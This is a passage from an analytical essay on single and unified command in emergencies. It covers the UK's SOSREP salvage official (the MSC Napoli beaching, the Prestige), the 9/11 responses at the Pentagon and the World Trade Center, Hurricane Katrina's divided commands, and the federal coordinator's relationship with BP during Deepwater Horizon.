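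The same edition barred the government's crisis centers from interfering in a maritime operation under the SOSREP's control. The SOSREP can also decide without asking anyone higher up. Ministers who dislike a decision can therefore back or replace the SOSREP, but they are not supposed to direct the operation. The rule is probably weaker in law than in practice, because the powers belong to the transport secretary, who delegates them. A minister could presumably withdraw the delegation during an emergency, but would then be responsible for the outcome.

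### Beaching the MSC Napoli

The hull of the container ship MSC Napoli failed near the engine room on 18 January 2007, while the ship was in the English Channel in waves up to nine meters high, according to MAIB's *Structural failure of container vessel MSC Napoli and subsequent beaching* (2008). The ship was carrying 2,318 containers and about 3,500 tonnes of fuel oil.

Middleton and the French authorities looked for a refuge on both sides of the Channel. If left at sea, the ship would probably break up and pollute the Channel, and the French coast had no suitable refuge within a reasonable distance. Middleton chose Portland Harbour, on the south coast of England, but the weather got worse during the tow and the ship's stern began to sink. According to *The UK Response to the Napoli Incident*, the officials had assumed from the start that the ship could sink at any time. It was now clear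 that it would not reach a port.

The remaining choice was between deep and shallow water. In deep water, the oil and cargo would have been hard to reach and might have leaked for a long time onto coasts that nobody could predict. In shallow water in Lyme Bay, some pollution of a highly valued coast was almost certain, but divers could reach the tanks. Middleton and the salvors ran the ship aground off Branscombe, in Devon, on 20 January, accepting this damage to avoid a possibly much larger loss.

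Middleton had consulted local authorities and environmental bodies as far as time allowed. Some of them were furious. One activist had told the officials "nowhere in Lyme Bay", according to *MSC Napoli*, an account by the transport insurer TT Club.

Divers emptied all the fuel tanks within eight weeks, according to the Environment Agency's *10 years since grounding of MSC Napoli* (2017). Containers washed ashore, and crowds carried off wine barrels, shampoo and BMW motorcycles still in their crates. Lighter plastics drifted as far as East Sussex. Salvors refloated the ship that summer, found it too badly damaged to tow and broke it up with explosives.

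By most accounts this was a good decision, but the outcome also depended on luck, including fine weather that helped the divers. Nobody can know whether the ship would have survived a few more hours under tow and reached Portland, which would have spared Branscombe. The post clearly made a quick decision possible. A decision that needed the agreement of a port, two counties and an environmental group would probably have come after the ship had sunk.

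### The Prestige, which Spain sent away

The hull of the tanker Prestige cracked in a storm off northwestern Spain on 13 November 2002, when the ship was carrying about 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The captain asked for a port of refuge. Spanish officials refused, ordered a tow out to sea and flew their own appointed master to the ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *Spanish Supreme Court Confirms $1.9B Judgement for Prestige Spill* (2018). Like the captain of the Amoco Cadiz, the Prestige's captain refused the tow while he waited for instructions from the ship's operators. He accepted it two and a half hours later. The ship broke up and sank on 19 November. It spilled an estimated 63,000 tonnes of oil, which reached more than a thousand beaches in Spain, France and Portugal, according to gCaptain.

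Spain had no SOSREP, but one official, José Luis López Sors, the head of the merchant marine department, did make the decision to order the ship out to sea. Putting one person in charge can speed up a decision without making it a good one.

Whether the decision was bad is also disputed. According to Claims Journal's *Spain* (2013), a Spanish court held that year that the government had been right to send the ship away, given what it knew at the time. The court acquitted the captain and the official of environmental crimes but convicted the captain of disobeying the authorities. In 2016 the Supreme Court found the captain criminally liable for the environmental damage but upheld the official's acquittal. Maritime Professional's *Captain Mangouras Scapegoated Again* argued that the state had thereby absolved itself, even though a refuge could have contained the oil.

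British policy, by contrast, had leaned towards shelter since before the Sea Empress. The government's survey of safe havens advised moving a damaged tanker to shelter and pumping its cargo into a sound ship, because the risk of a large spill grew the longer the oil stayed on board in the open sea. The SOSREP makes that advice easier to follow, as the designated authority for granting refuge who does not need the port's consent. But the Prestige carried about 22 times as much oil as the Napoli and posed a much greater pollution risk to any town near the refuge, so it is far from certain that a SOSREP would have let it in.

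### A collision in the North Sea

On 10 March 2025 the container ship Solong hit the Stena Immaculate, an American tanker anchored off the Humber Estuary in northeast England. The tanker was carrying 220,000 barrels of jet fuel, and both ships caught fire. Rescuers brought 36 of the 37 crew members ashore, and the other, Mark Pernia of the Solong, is believed to have died.

Lisa Tuckwell, the deputy SOSREP, led the response to the tanker accident, according to *Lisa Tuckwell*, a profile by the marine engineers' institute IMarEST. The salvage remained a private job. Crowley, the tanker's operator, hired the Dutch firm Boskalis two days after the collision, according to Cedre's *MV Stena Immaculate*. When the Solong was under tow to Aberdeen, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency called further salvage decisions about it "now a commercial matter", according to Riviera's *Solong starts tow to Aberdeen,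 Stena Immaculate salvage continues*.

This is the usual pattern. Stephan Hennig, the SOSREP since 2018, told Royal Museums Greenwich that no country can have enough equipment to be everywhere, so the authorities must make sure that the commercial parties do their duty. A SOSREP without salvors could do very little. The risk of a team walking off the job, an old worry of MAIB's, therefore still limits what the SOSREP can sensibly order.

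### Objections to giving one person the decision

The post lets an unelected official put a leaking ship on a beach, and ministers' power to refuse, the usual democratic check, is deliberately weak. Defenders reply that accountability comes afterwards. Devon held a local inquiry into the Napoli, and the agency gave it a 103-page report on what officials had done, according to MarineLink. An inquiry is also easier when it is known who made the decisions. MAIB needed about 100 interviews to establish what had happened to the Sea Empress, partly because nobody had kept detailed records. But an inquiry can't undo a spill, and it is most useful if the government is willing to replace a SOSREP who performed badly.

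The SOSREP is also less independent than the title suggests. According to HM Coastguard's *What is the Secretary of State’s Representative for Maritime Salvage and Intervention?*, the SOSREP reports to the director of HM Coastguard and to the offshore petroleum regulator, even though the coastguard runs other parts of the same response. The UK P&I Club's *The SOSREP* nevertheless calls the holder independent and impartial. That judgment carries some weight because the club insures ships, and insurers often pay for what the SOSREP orders.

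Another objection is that everything depends on one person's judgment. The SOSREP should consult where time permits but does not have to accept the advice. In practice the SOSREP has a deputy and specialist advisers, and usually leaves the technical work to the salvors, so several people would have to miss a mistake for it to go through. But a single official can still decide badly without the right information. At Milford Haven, a SOSREP whom nobody had told about the 19.2 meters or the tides could have made the same mistakes with more confidence. The stronger argument for the post is that one person who must answer for the plan has a reason to ask the pilots.

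Bays, in *UK SOSREP proves successful*, saw a causal link between government intervention and the rising cost of salvage, and asked whether the SOSREP reduces costs indirectly by preventing pollution. Officials who order extra tugs do not usually pay for them. At Milford Haven, though, MAIB thought that more tugs might have arrived earlier if the salvors had planned without regard to cost from the start.

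The local objection is the hardest to answer. The agency's plan acknowledges that bringing a ship into shelter may move the pollution to a place that would otherwise have escaped it. The local authority then usually has to organize the shore clean-up. A harbor that obeys an order could in principle be prosecuted for the resulting pollution, and the government is unlikely to offer it a legal indemnity. The plan assures harbors that prosecuting them would rarely, if ever, be in the public interest.

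Somebody has to compare the risks to different coasts, and no town can be expected to volunteer to take in a ship in distress. That justifies taking the decision away from the town, but it doesn't justify making the town pay for the consequences. The government could settle in advance who pays without weakening the SOSREP.

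## From 11 September 2001 to Hurricane Katrina

Britain responded to the Sea Empress by giving one official the final say over ships in distress. After the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States instead pressed all its emergency services to adopt the same system, the Incident Command System (ICS) that California's fire agencies had developed. The responses on the morning of the attacks seemed to support this approach. At the Pentagon, in Arlington, Virginia, firefighters, police, the FBI and the military worked under one command, while at the World Trade Center in New York the fire and police departments worked from separate command posts.

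### A county fire department at the Pentagon

American Airlines Flight 77 hit the west side of the Pentagon at 9:37 a.m., killing 125 people in the building and all 64 on board. Several authorities had a claim to lead the response. Arlington County's fire department was responsible for fire and rescue, but the secretary of defense controlled the building. Because this was a terrorist attack, the Justice Department was the lead federal agency and the FBI ran its operations on the ground.

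The fire department established command at 9:41. Its chief, Edward Plaugher, made Assistant Chief James Schwartz the incident commander and stayed free to deal with the press and find outside help, according to Arlington County's after-action report. Two fire officers, one of them from the nearby airport's fire department, then warned that part of the building was about to fall, and Schwartz ordered everyone away from it at 9:55. That section collapsed two minutes later and injured no responders.

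At 6 p.m. Schwartz gathered the organizations in the defense secretary's press briefing room, explained how ICS worked and said that his single command would become a unified one. The team included the county police, the FBI, the Defense Department and FEMA. It met four times a day, and the fire department kept the authority to make final decisions, which the basic design of unified command does not give to any one organization. On 21 September, when the fire and rescue work was over, the fire department handed the site to the FBI, which still had a crime scene to investigate. Because they led in turn, the two organizations did not have to decide which of them outranked the other.

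The arrangement had weak points. Special Agent Chris Combs, the FBI's liaison to the region's fire departments, joined Schwartz at the start. At about 10:15 he told Schwartz that another hijacked airliner was 20 minutes away, and he confirmed this with the airport control tower over a borrowed radio. Schwartz cleared the site and kept it clear until they learned that the plane had crashed in Pennsylvania. Around midday the FBI set up its own command post elsewhere and moved Combs there, leaving no senior FBI agent beside Schwartz to check later warnings. Schwartz cleared the site twice more, that afternoon and the following morning, for planes that turned out to be carrying the attorney general and the head of FEMA. These false alarms exhausted the crews and interrupted the firefighting. Combs returned on 13 September, at Schwartz's request.

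The District of Columbia's fire department never fully joined the command. Arlington's dispatch center had asked it to hold a set number of units near the Pentagon until they were called forward. Instead, a force about three times that size drove straight to the fire. Its crews often worked well beside the others, but its commanders stayed independent, and Schwartz could not make them join. The county's report recommended replacing units that refuse to work under a common command, which is practical only if enough other units are available.

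A contractor wrote the report for the county from interviews with about 475 participants, so its lavish praise of the county's leaders deserves some caution. Its account of the false alarms and the independent fire department is easier to trust, because the participants had little reason to publicize either.

### Separate posts at the World Trade Center

In July 2001 Mayor Rudolph Giuliani of New York updated a directive under which one agency would act as incident commander in each type of emergency. The mayor's Office of Emergency Management was to coordinate the agencies at the scene. But according to *Heroism and Horror*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the police and fire departments each still considered themselves operationally independent.

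The first plane hit the North Tower at 8:46 and the second hit the South Tower at 9:03. The police accepted that the fire department had the lead, and the two departments had a rough understanding that firefighters would clear the upper floors while police guided people away from the buildings. Fire chiefs worked from the tower lobbies and from a main post on West Street. The police Emergency Service Unit ran its own rescue teams from the corner of Church and Vesey streets, on its own radio channels. The mayor's office was supposed to connect the two departments. Its headquarters were on the 23rd floor of a building next to the towers, and its staff left at about 9:30, before representatives of any other agency had arrived.

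At the World Trade Center, cooperation between police rescue teams and fire chiefs depended largely on who was in the lobby. The first police team tried to report to the fire chiefs in the North Tower lobby, but the chiefs rebuffed it, and the mayor's staff there did not intervene. In the South Tower lobby, another member of the mayor's staff made sure that a second team checked in, and the team agreed to support the firefighters. A third team entered the North Tower on another level and did not try to check in.

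Police helicopter crews could see the upper floors, but the fire chiefs in the North Tower got no reports from the crews. One chief later said that people watching television knew more than he did. The fire department had a communications van that could use the helicopters' radio channel, but it was in a garage for repairs that morning.

The police also ran the city's 911 telephone line. By 8:57 fire chiefs had decided that everyone in both towers should leave, but nobody told the operators. For the next hour, operators often kept advising callers to stay where they were.

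The South Tower collapsed at 9:59 and put the fire department's command posts out of action. Many chiefs did not learn of the collapse until after the North Tower had also fallen, at 10:28. The officer running the police rescue teams saw the South Tower fall, and by 10:00 he had ordered his teams out of the North Tower and told them why. Fire chiefs also ordered an evacuation within minutes, but most of their messages did not mention that the South Tower had collapsed. The fire department lost 343 people that day, the Port Authority's police force 37 and the city's police 23.

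### How much did the command structure matter?

It is unclear how far separate commands contributed to the firefighters' deaths, and the 9/11 Commission thought there were too many variables to quantify the harm. No police helicopter crew had predicted either collapse before the South Tower fell. A fire department boat crew immediately reported that collapse on the department's own dispatch channel, but the people at the scene who should have heard the report had fled their posts. At most 32 fire companies that had been dispatched to the North Tower were inside it, and at least 24 of them still received the order to leave. Many of their members died because they stopped to help people who could not walk, tried to regroup, or saw no need to hurry.

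The police officer's information might have helped most with the last of these. Several firefighters who survived thought they and others would have left faster if they had known the South Tower had collapsed. But a shared radio channel might not have been enough. A police officer who passed firefighters on the stairs thought some of them refused to take orders from police, and at least one firefighter said he would not have taken such an order that morning. Another firefighter said the police had run past him without a word.

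The Commission was surer about civilians, perhaps too sure, and judged that poor coordination had not harmed their evacuation. The evidence for this is strong for people below the floors that the planes hit. Of the 2,052 civilians who died and whose workplaces the Commission could identify, only 110 worked below the impact. But the Commission also found that people higher in the South Tower, where one staircase was passable for a time, may have been harmed because 911 operators could not tell callers that going down was their only hope. Some climbed toward a locked roof. A joint command is meant to handle tasks such as getting the fire chiefs' decision to a telephone line run by the police.

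The Commission gave three reasons for the better result at the Pentagon: the responders trusted one another, they had adopted ICS, and they planned as a region. These reasons are hard to separate. Governments around Washington had agreed on a common version of ICS in March 2001, only six months before the attack. Their police officers, firefighters and FBI agents had worked together for years at presidential inaugurations and international conferences, and many fire chiefs had served in each other's departments. New York had a written command directive, but its police and fire departments had not learned to work under it.

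The physical differences probably mattered at least as much. The Commission called the two experiences "not comparable". The Pentagon attack left one crash site at ground level, with no other buildings close by. The site was easy to close off, and the incident commander could see it from his post. In New York, rescuers faced two 110-story towers in a complex where up to 50,000 people worked.

The warnings at the two sites came at almost the same time. At about 9:57, a paramedic told New York's most senior fire chief that an engineer thought the towers were in imminent danger of collapse, and the South Tower fell two minutes later. Two minutes had been enough to move crews away from a damaged section of the Pentagon, a five-story building. But one fire chief in the South Tower had climbed to the 78th floor, and even a perfect chain of command could not have brought him down in time.

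A single command post could also have made things worse. If the police commander had joined the fire chiefs on West Street, the collapse would have put him out of action too, and his teams might not have heard his clear order to leave. A joint command at a dangerous site therefore needs a second post with someone ready to take over.

The 9/11 Commission wanted cities to have a unified command that could deploy all police, fire and other responders. It criticized the plan New York adopted in May 2004, which let several agencies lead jointly but did not require one command post that could direct everyone. It also noted that the responses at the World Trade Center and the Pentagon had suffered from overloaded radios and from responders who came without orders, and it expected these problems to recur in any emergency of that size.

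### Making the system national

Before the Commission reported, President George W. Bush (2003) issued *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5*, dated 28 February, which ordered the creation of a single national system for managing incidents. According to Domestic Preparedness, a trade publication, the attacks had revealed that nobody clearly had the job of coordinating a large incident that fell outside the Stafford Act, the law under which presidents declare disasters and release federal aid. The directive gave that job to the secretary of the new Department of Homeland Security, as Police Chief's *The National Incident Management System* explains.

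The Department of Homeland Security issued the National Incident Management System (NIMS) on 1 March 2004. The president could not order a county fire department to reorganize, so Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5 required state and local governments to adopt NIMS from the 2005 fiscal year if they wanted federal preparedness grants. A county can formally adopt NIMS by passing a resolution in one evening, but training people takes much longer, which may explain the gap between adoption and compliance in Good's 2012 survey.

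A separate National Response Plan, about 600 pages long, set out how federal agencies would work together and required them to use NIMS. It provided for two senior federal officials at a major disaster. The federal coordinating officer, a post that came from the Stafford Act, was supposed to run the federal response and was the only official on the scene who could commit federal disaster money. The principal federal official represented the secretary of homeland security and was not supposed to direct operations. In April 2005, four months before Hurricane Katrina, a national exercise showed that participants were confused about the difference between these roles.

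### A flood that took the command posts

Katrina reached the Gulf coast on 29 August 2005, and floodwater broke through the levees of New Orleans. An ICS organization grows from the first local officer to take command, but in New Orleans the flood disabled the city's emergency center, its police headquarters and the headquarters of the Louisiana National Guard. The town of Waveland, Mississippi, lost all its public buildings and the supplies it had set aside for the storm. A committee of the House of Representatives described the results in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006).

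At the Superdome, the New Orleans stadium where many people had taken shelter, police and National Guard officers worked in the same building and could talk face to face. Guard officers told the committee that the police had been in charge, but the senior police officer there said the Guard had been. Scott Wells, a FEMA official who arrived on the Wednesday after the storm, found "nobody in charge, and no unified command". At the city's convention center, where another crowd had gathered, nobody tried to set up a command until Friday.

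Inadequate training was part of the trouble. Louisiana hired a consultant whose staff taught ICS to the people in the state's emergency center on the two days after the hurricane arrived. Wells thought this only added to the confusion. Mississippi had trained its county emergency managers before the storm, and the federal coordinating officer there said the system had worked well. This supports the idea that practice matters, though it is one official's opinion. Alabama's emergency center also ran smoothly, and in one case found vehicles for a police search in little more than an hour, but the storm did far less damage there.

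Accounts differ on how badly Louisiana performed. Michael Brown, the head of FEMA, called the state "dysfunctional" and said that he could not work out who ran its emergency center. Jeff Smith, the state's coordinating officer, replied that he ran it and that Brown could have found him standing next to FEMA's own coordinator. Committee staff listened to recordings of the center's conference calls with the parishes, Louisiana's equivalent of counties. They found that the calls before the storm were orderly and that Smith was clearly in charge. But the parishes lost their communications on the day of the storm and could not hold another conference call until 9 September, so the recordings do not cover the worst days.

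### Three federal commands

Smith told the committee that the federal government had run three separate commands, and investigators found ample evidence for this. The federal coordinating officer, William Lokey, worked with Smith at the state's emergency center in Baton Rouge. Brown was the first principal federal official, followed by Coast Guard Admiral Thad Allen. Allen set up his own command in New Orleans and began directing operations, which FEMA officials said exceeded his legal authority. Lieutenant General Russel Honoré commanded the active-duty troops from a Navy ship docked in New Orleans.

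Under the official procedure, a parish that wanted soldiers had to ask the state, which asked Lokey, who passed the request to a Defense Department officer. Honoré took requests directly from parishes. This bypassed Lokey, who still praised him for "doing what had to be done to get things moving". Going around a broken procedure probably got help to some people sooner, but it meant that Lokey, who was supposed to set priorities for federal help, could not know what the largest federal force was doing.

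The department eventually made Allen the federal coordinating officer as well as the principal federal official after discovering, according to Smith, that he could not commit money in his original post. The double appointment let him both direct the federal response and pay for it. This removed one source of rivalry but did not give him control over the military. A 2006 memo for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure explained that the coordinating officer could not command other federal agencies, especially the Defense Department, and that only the president could unify them. Allen faced a different version of the problem in the Gulf five years later, when much of the equipment belonged to an oil company.

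Divided command hurt some operations more than others. The Coast Guard ran its helicopter rescues from one base and the Louisiana National Guard ran its own from the Superdome. Captain Bruce Jones, who led the Coast Guard's air operations, thought this was an effective way to divide the work, and the crews saved many lives. The committee's strongest evidence against the arrangement was that rescuers had no common plan for where to take people, so some survivors waited for days on high ground or in shelters without food or water.

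### The Guard and the Army

A governor normally commands a state's National Guard, and the president commands active-duty troops. About 50,000 Guard members and 22,000 active-duty personnel served after Katrina. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that the Defense Department's disaster plan had not divided the work between them.

The evacuation of the Superdome shows the harm this could do. On the night after the storm, Phil Parr of FEMA and a Guard officer worked on a plan to empty the stadium by helicopter. It was ready by Wednesday morning, and they thought the evacuation would take 30 hours. Meanwhile, Governor Kathleen Blanco had told the head of the Louisiana Guard, Major General Bennett Landreneau, to ask Honoré for active-duty help. Landreneau then told his officers at the stadium to stop planning, because Honoré would take charge. FEMA did not know about the request. Parr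 estimated that the change delayed the evacuation by 24 hours. He was defending his own untested plan, but even a delay of a few hours mattered to the people inside.

The Bush administration tried to put the Guard and the active-duty troops under one commander, and Blanco refused. The House committee blamed her refusal for delaying the arrival of active-duty troops, but her refusal can explain only part of the delay, since the president could send those troops under their own commander, and did. The delay also had earlier causes. Northern Command, the military headquarters responsible for operations inside the United States, had started its alert procedures before the storm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hurricane Katrina* (2006). But it had no specific requests or clear guidance from FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security, and it scheduled most of its help to arrive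 many days later, according to Government Executive's *Poor communications slowed military's hurricane response* (2005).

A governor also has reasons to be wary of such an offer. The officer commanding the state's own force would answer to the president as well as the governor, and the two might want different things. Federal law generally keeps active-duty soldiers out of police work, while Guard members under a governor can do it, so a merged command would have had to keep track of who could make arrests. Paul McHale, an assistant secretary of defense, later called the divided military command "workable, but not unified".

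### Which government outranks the other?

The White House published its own review on 23 February 2006, eight days after the release of the House committee's report, which found fault at every level of government. The White House review blamed inexperienced managers and a lack of planning, discipline and leadership, according to WUTC's *White House Report* (2006), a public radio summary. The president's homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, said that the National Response Plan "didn't measure up", The Washington Times (2006) reported. The review called for immediate changes in 11 areas, mainly to improve coordination among federal, state and local officials.

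Better managers and a clearer plan would have helped with much of this. They could have settled who ran the Superdome and merged the two federal posts before the storm. They could not have settled the dispute between Blanco and the president, because in the American system a governor is not the president's subordinate, and a mayor or a governor has no power over federal troops. ICS relies on the governments at the top to agree or to accept that one of them has the leading role.

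At the Pentagon, federal officials let James Schwartz, a county fire chief, make the final decisions, although no county outranks the Defense Department or the FBI. They probably went along because the most urgent problem was plainly a fire, and because some of them knew and trusted the local chiefs. Schwartz also asked for control of only one site, for about ten days. In Louisiana after Hurricane Katrina, the emergency was at once a flood, a mass evacuation, a breakdown of policing and a vast supply problem, and each of these gave a different government a reason to lead.

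The president can settle part of the question by taking the Guard into federal service, even over a governor's objection. That would put the military forces under one commander, but it would take away the governor's main force in the middle of a disaster and limit the Guard's use for policing. The state and city police, the fire departments and the hospitals would still be outside the chain of command. One commentator in Government Executive's article thought the country might have to accept this divided command unless it was willing to federalize its first responders quickly in a crisis and rethink the Constitution.

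A governor and a president could agree in writing on one officer to command both forces and set the limits of that officer's power in advance, much as forest managers delegate authority to fire commanders by letter. This would not require changing anyone's rank. The administration proposed its merger after New Orleans had flooded, when Blanco had little time to study the terms and accepting could look like an admission that the state had failed. The same proposal might have been easier to accept before the hurricane season.

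## Deepwater Horizon: a federal commander and the company that owned the well

After Hurricane Katrina, Louisiana and the federal government never agreed on who should lead. For oil spills, Congress had put a federal officer in charge 15 years before the hurricane. The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 still strained this arrangement, because the officer could not reach the leak without equipment from the company responsible for it.

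On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and set fire to the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and the rig sank two days later. Oil flowed from the well, 5,000 feet under water and about 45 miles offshore, until 15 July. Nearly five million barrels escaped, the most in any marine spill in US waters up to then, according to MIT Sloan (2024). Every four or five days the well released as much oil as the tanker Exxon Valdez had spilled in Alaska in 1989.

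### The law after Exxon Valdez

Six contingency plans applied to the Exxon Valdez spill, among them a national plan, Alaska's plan and Exxon's own, yet responders had trouble communicating and getting equipment into place. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. In 1994, regulators expanded the National Contingency Plan, the federal rules for responding to oil and chemical spills, and strengthened the role of the on-scene coordinator, the federal official who directs the response. This history comes from *Decision-Making Within the Unified Command*, a draft staff paper of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Barack Obama appointed after the spill.

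In coastal waters the coordinator is a Coast Guard officer, usually the one in charge of the nearest port, who is assigned the role before any spill happens. The Clean Water Act lets the president direct federal, state and private efforts to remove oil, and later delegations pass that power to Coast Guard field commanders. When a spill substantially threatens public health or welfare, the coordinator must direct the whole response. In other spills, the coordinator can supervise while the polluter does the work.

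The legal term for the polluter is the "responsible party". For an offshore well, this is the company that holds the lease or permit, so in 2010 it was mainly BP, although the rig belonged to a contractor, Transocean. The responsible party pays for the clean-up and the damage, joins the unified command and normally does much of the work. The government deliberately keeps little clean-up equipment of its own, because a company knows its own facility and it is simpler for the company to pay at once than for the government to pay and sue later.

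A federal trust fund covers what the responsible party does not pay, up to $1 billion per spill. By 19 September 2010 BP had reportedly spent more than $9.5 billion on the Gulf response. A smaller company might have gone bankrupt, and the fund would then have run out long before the work was finished.

The law also bases the civil penalty on the number of barrels spilled, which gives a company a reason to want the oil stopped and a reason to prefer a low count. The statute set a basic rate of $1,000 a barrel and a rate of $3,000 for gross negligence. At the government's early estimate of 5,000 barrels a day, BP would have owed about $435 million at the basic rate for 87 days of oil. At the final estimate of 4.9 million barrels, it would have owed $4.9 billion.

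### Does the coordinator have 51 percent of the vote?

The unified command does not vote, although people who work on spills sometimes say that the coordinator holds "51 percent" of the vote. The national plan provides for voting only among the federal agencies on the National Response Team, an advisory panel. The regulation, as CustomsMobile reproduced it in February 2026, describes a system that brings together the federal government, the state and the responsible party, and in which the coordinator "maintains authority". A Coast Guard instruction on ICS, *COMDTINST 3120.14*, similarly leaves the coordinator with "ultimate authority".

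The saying is therefore right that the coordinator prevails, but wrong about why. A shareholder with 51 percent wins every vote, whereas the coordinator does not need a vote and can act even if everybody else objects. The fire agencies' version of unified command has no such tie-breaker. The saying does no harm as a reminder to look for agreement first, but it is misleading if people take it to mean that a majority is enough to control what happens. In the Gulf, the coordinator could forbid BP to take an action at the wellhead but could not carry out an alternative.

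### Three layers of command

By 15 July the response involved about 44,000 people, more than 6,870 vessels and five states. It had three layers:

- Incident command posts ran the daily work. The post in Houston, at BP's headquarters there, dealt with the well. Posts in Houma, Louisiana, and Mobile, Alabama, ran most of the clean-up, and smaller posts in Galveston and Miami covered areas with less oil.
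- The unified area command, in Louisiana, supervised the posts. The on-scene coordinator led it and shared it with the states' representatives and BP.
- The National Incident Commander, Admiral Thad Allen, handled national resources, politicians and the press, mostly from Washington.

Coast Guard officers and BP employees worked together at the lower levels, and in some chains of command a Coast Guard member reported to a BP employee. ICS allows this, but it probably did little to convince outsiders that the government was in charge.

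Allen, who had taken over the federal response to Katrina five years earlier, was the first National Incident Commander. The Coast Guard can name one only after declaring a "spill of national significance", and it declared its first on 29 April 2010, nine days after the blowout. Under the regulation, the commander coordinates resources nationally and takes over from the coordinator in communicating with the public and the affected governments. The regulation covers little else, so Allen largely defined the job himself. He saw himself as a relief valve, keeping national politics away from the people doing the work.

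Even Allen's power to give orders was uncertain for a time, because it came with his position as head of the Coast Guard, which he left on 25 May. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010), he wrote that he could direct BP after that date only because Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, delegated the power to him.

On paper, the government approved everything BP did at the well. BP wrote a detailed procedure for each operation. Officials in Houston from the Coast Guard and the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, checked it for hazards and sent it to Louisiana. There a senior MMS official checked it again and the coordinator gave final approval. But MMS had at most five employees in Houston, one of whom compared the work to standing in a hurricane and missed more than half the meetings he was supposed to attend.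 The MMS employees checked whether BP's plans were safe and met the regulations, but not whether they were likely to work. When officials in Washington asked two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company. These accounts come from staff interviews for *Stopping the Spill*, a second draft paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill.

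Allen counted 17 directives that he issued to BP to stop the flow of oil and gas, and cited them as evidence that the government was in command. As far as the commission's staff could tell, he gave his first directive about BP's plans for the well on 8 July, in the twelfth week. If so, almost all the directives came in the final stage, which weakens his argument somewhat. Before then, the coordinator gave the orders. Rear Admiral James Watson, who became coordinator on 1 June, ordered BP on 8 June to produce a plan within 72 hours for collecting the oil safely, and on 19 June required it to submit every pending decision about containment for government review.

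### How much oil was coming out

BP's early estimate of the flow was 1,000 barrels a day. On 28 April the government raised it to 5,000, on the advice of the federal ocean and weather agency, NOAA. Grist (2010), summarizing the commission staff's findings, traced this figure to the rough guess of one NOAA scientist who was not an expert in estimating flow. The 5,000 figure remained the official estimate for a month. On 27 May a team of government and university scientists produced a preliminary range whose lower end was 12,000 to 25,000 barrels a day. In August the government settled on 53,000 to 62,000. BP has argued that the resulting estimate of the total spill is 20% to 50% too high.

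BP could not veto an official estimate, but it had the robot submarines and the video, and it controlled the traffic above the well. Every scientist the commission's staff interviewed about the flow needed pictures, samples or other data from the source, and BP's control over access frustrated some of them. The coordinator could have ordered BP to measure the flow or to let others measure it. Nobody seems to have treated measurement as urgent in the first weeks, perhaps because responders expected BP to close the well soon.

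It is unclear whether the error affected the response on the coast. Coast Guard officers insisted that they had never believed the low numbers and had planned for the worst case. But the government added the national layer of command only after the estimate had risen fivefold, so a more accurate estimate might have brought help sooner.

The size of the flow mattered more at the well. In early May BP lowered a 98-ton steel dome over the main leak to funnel the oil up to a ship. BP publicly predicted that this would remove about 85% of the oil, but the ship could process only 15,000 barrels a day. At a flow of 60,000 barrels a day, 85% would have been 51,000. The dome failed anyway, because gas and cold water formed an icy slush that blocked the opening and made the dome float. Government officials thought the size of the flow was part of the reason the slush formed so quickly.

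In its next big attempt, the "top kill", BP pumped heavy drilling mud into the top of the well to push the oil back down. Paul Tooms, BP's vice president of engineering, recalled that the planned pumping rates were unlikely to work if the flow was above 15,000 barrels a day. On the day the operation began, 26 May, a BP engineer told a senior administration official that the limit was about 13,000. The official replied that a government team was about to announce a higher estimate of the flow, and the engineer said there might be some margin. The coordinator approved the operation, and it went ahead. BP tried three times in three days, pumping up to 80 barrels of mud a minute, and then stopped.

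One contractor who worked on the top kill told the commission's staff that the flow rate did not affect its chances of success, but the staff found nobody who agreed with him. Several government scientists came to think that the oil had blown the mud back out of the well. BP instead suspected at the time that safety disks in the well's steel lining had collapsed and let the mud escape sideways into the rock. If so, closing the well at the top could force oil out through the same holes and up through the sea floor, where nobody could contain it. BP and the government therefore dropped the idea of sealing the well and concentrated on collecting oil from it.

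The well stayed open for another 48 days, during which about half of the oil escaped. The low estimate probably led BP to try something that could not work, and then to misread why it had failed. But the estimate may not explain all of the delay, since government scientists also thought the collapsed disks were plausible, and the equipment that finally closed the well might not have been ready much sooner.

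The episode also damaged the government's credibility. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes another staff paper's conclusion that the underestimates made the government look either "not fully competent" or "not fully candid".

### The order to use less dispersant

Dispersants are chemicals that break floating oil into small droplets that mix into the water. They can keep oil off a marsh but may harm sea life. Planners in the Gulf had considered this trade-off years earlier and had approved dispersants in advance for use on the surface, at least three miles from shore. The first coordinator, Captain Joseph Paradis, started using them in the earliest days. Pumping dispersant into the oil at the wellhead was a new technique, so the Coast Guard asked the Regional Response Team, the area's panel of agencies, for permission, and the team allowed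 tests.

As public concern grew, the decision moved to Washington. Lisa Jackson, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, bypassed the panel and issued directives that Coast Guard officers also signed. On 26 May, after discussions with the agency, the coordinator issued an addendum requiring a significant reduction in dispersant use.

The exemptions were broad. According to the *On Scene Coordinator Report Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2011), the coordinator continued to approve dispersant at the wellhead. Ships near the well could also use it to suppress vapors that endangered their crews. Aircraft could spray it when the weather made skimming and burning ineffective, or when a slick was heading for land and nothing else could stop it in time. A coordinator who thought dispersant was necessary could usually find an exemption that applied, and so kept most of the daily decisions under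 the policy set by Jackson's agency.

Coast Guard responders resented the change. They wondered why political appointees who had taken no part in the planning were replacing its results. Allen thought officials should have asked the regional panel, or an interagency group on his staff, to weigh the harm from dispersant against the harm from oil on the shore, and he said bluntly that they had not done so.

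There is a reasonable case for Jackson's intervention, though. The advance approval covered dispersant use at the surface of the sea, and no planner had studied the effects of releasing large quantities a mile down over several months. BP, as the responsible party, may also have had an interest in using too much, because thinly dispersed oil is harder to document than an oiled beach. That was a reason for someone outside the partnership with BP to review dispersant use, but it did not justify leaving out the panel, whose members had local knowledge and did not work for BP. After the change, responders and the public could no longer tell who had the final say on dispersants.

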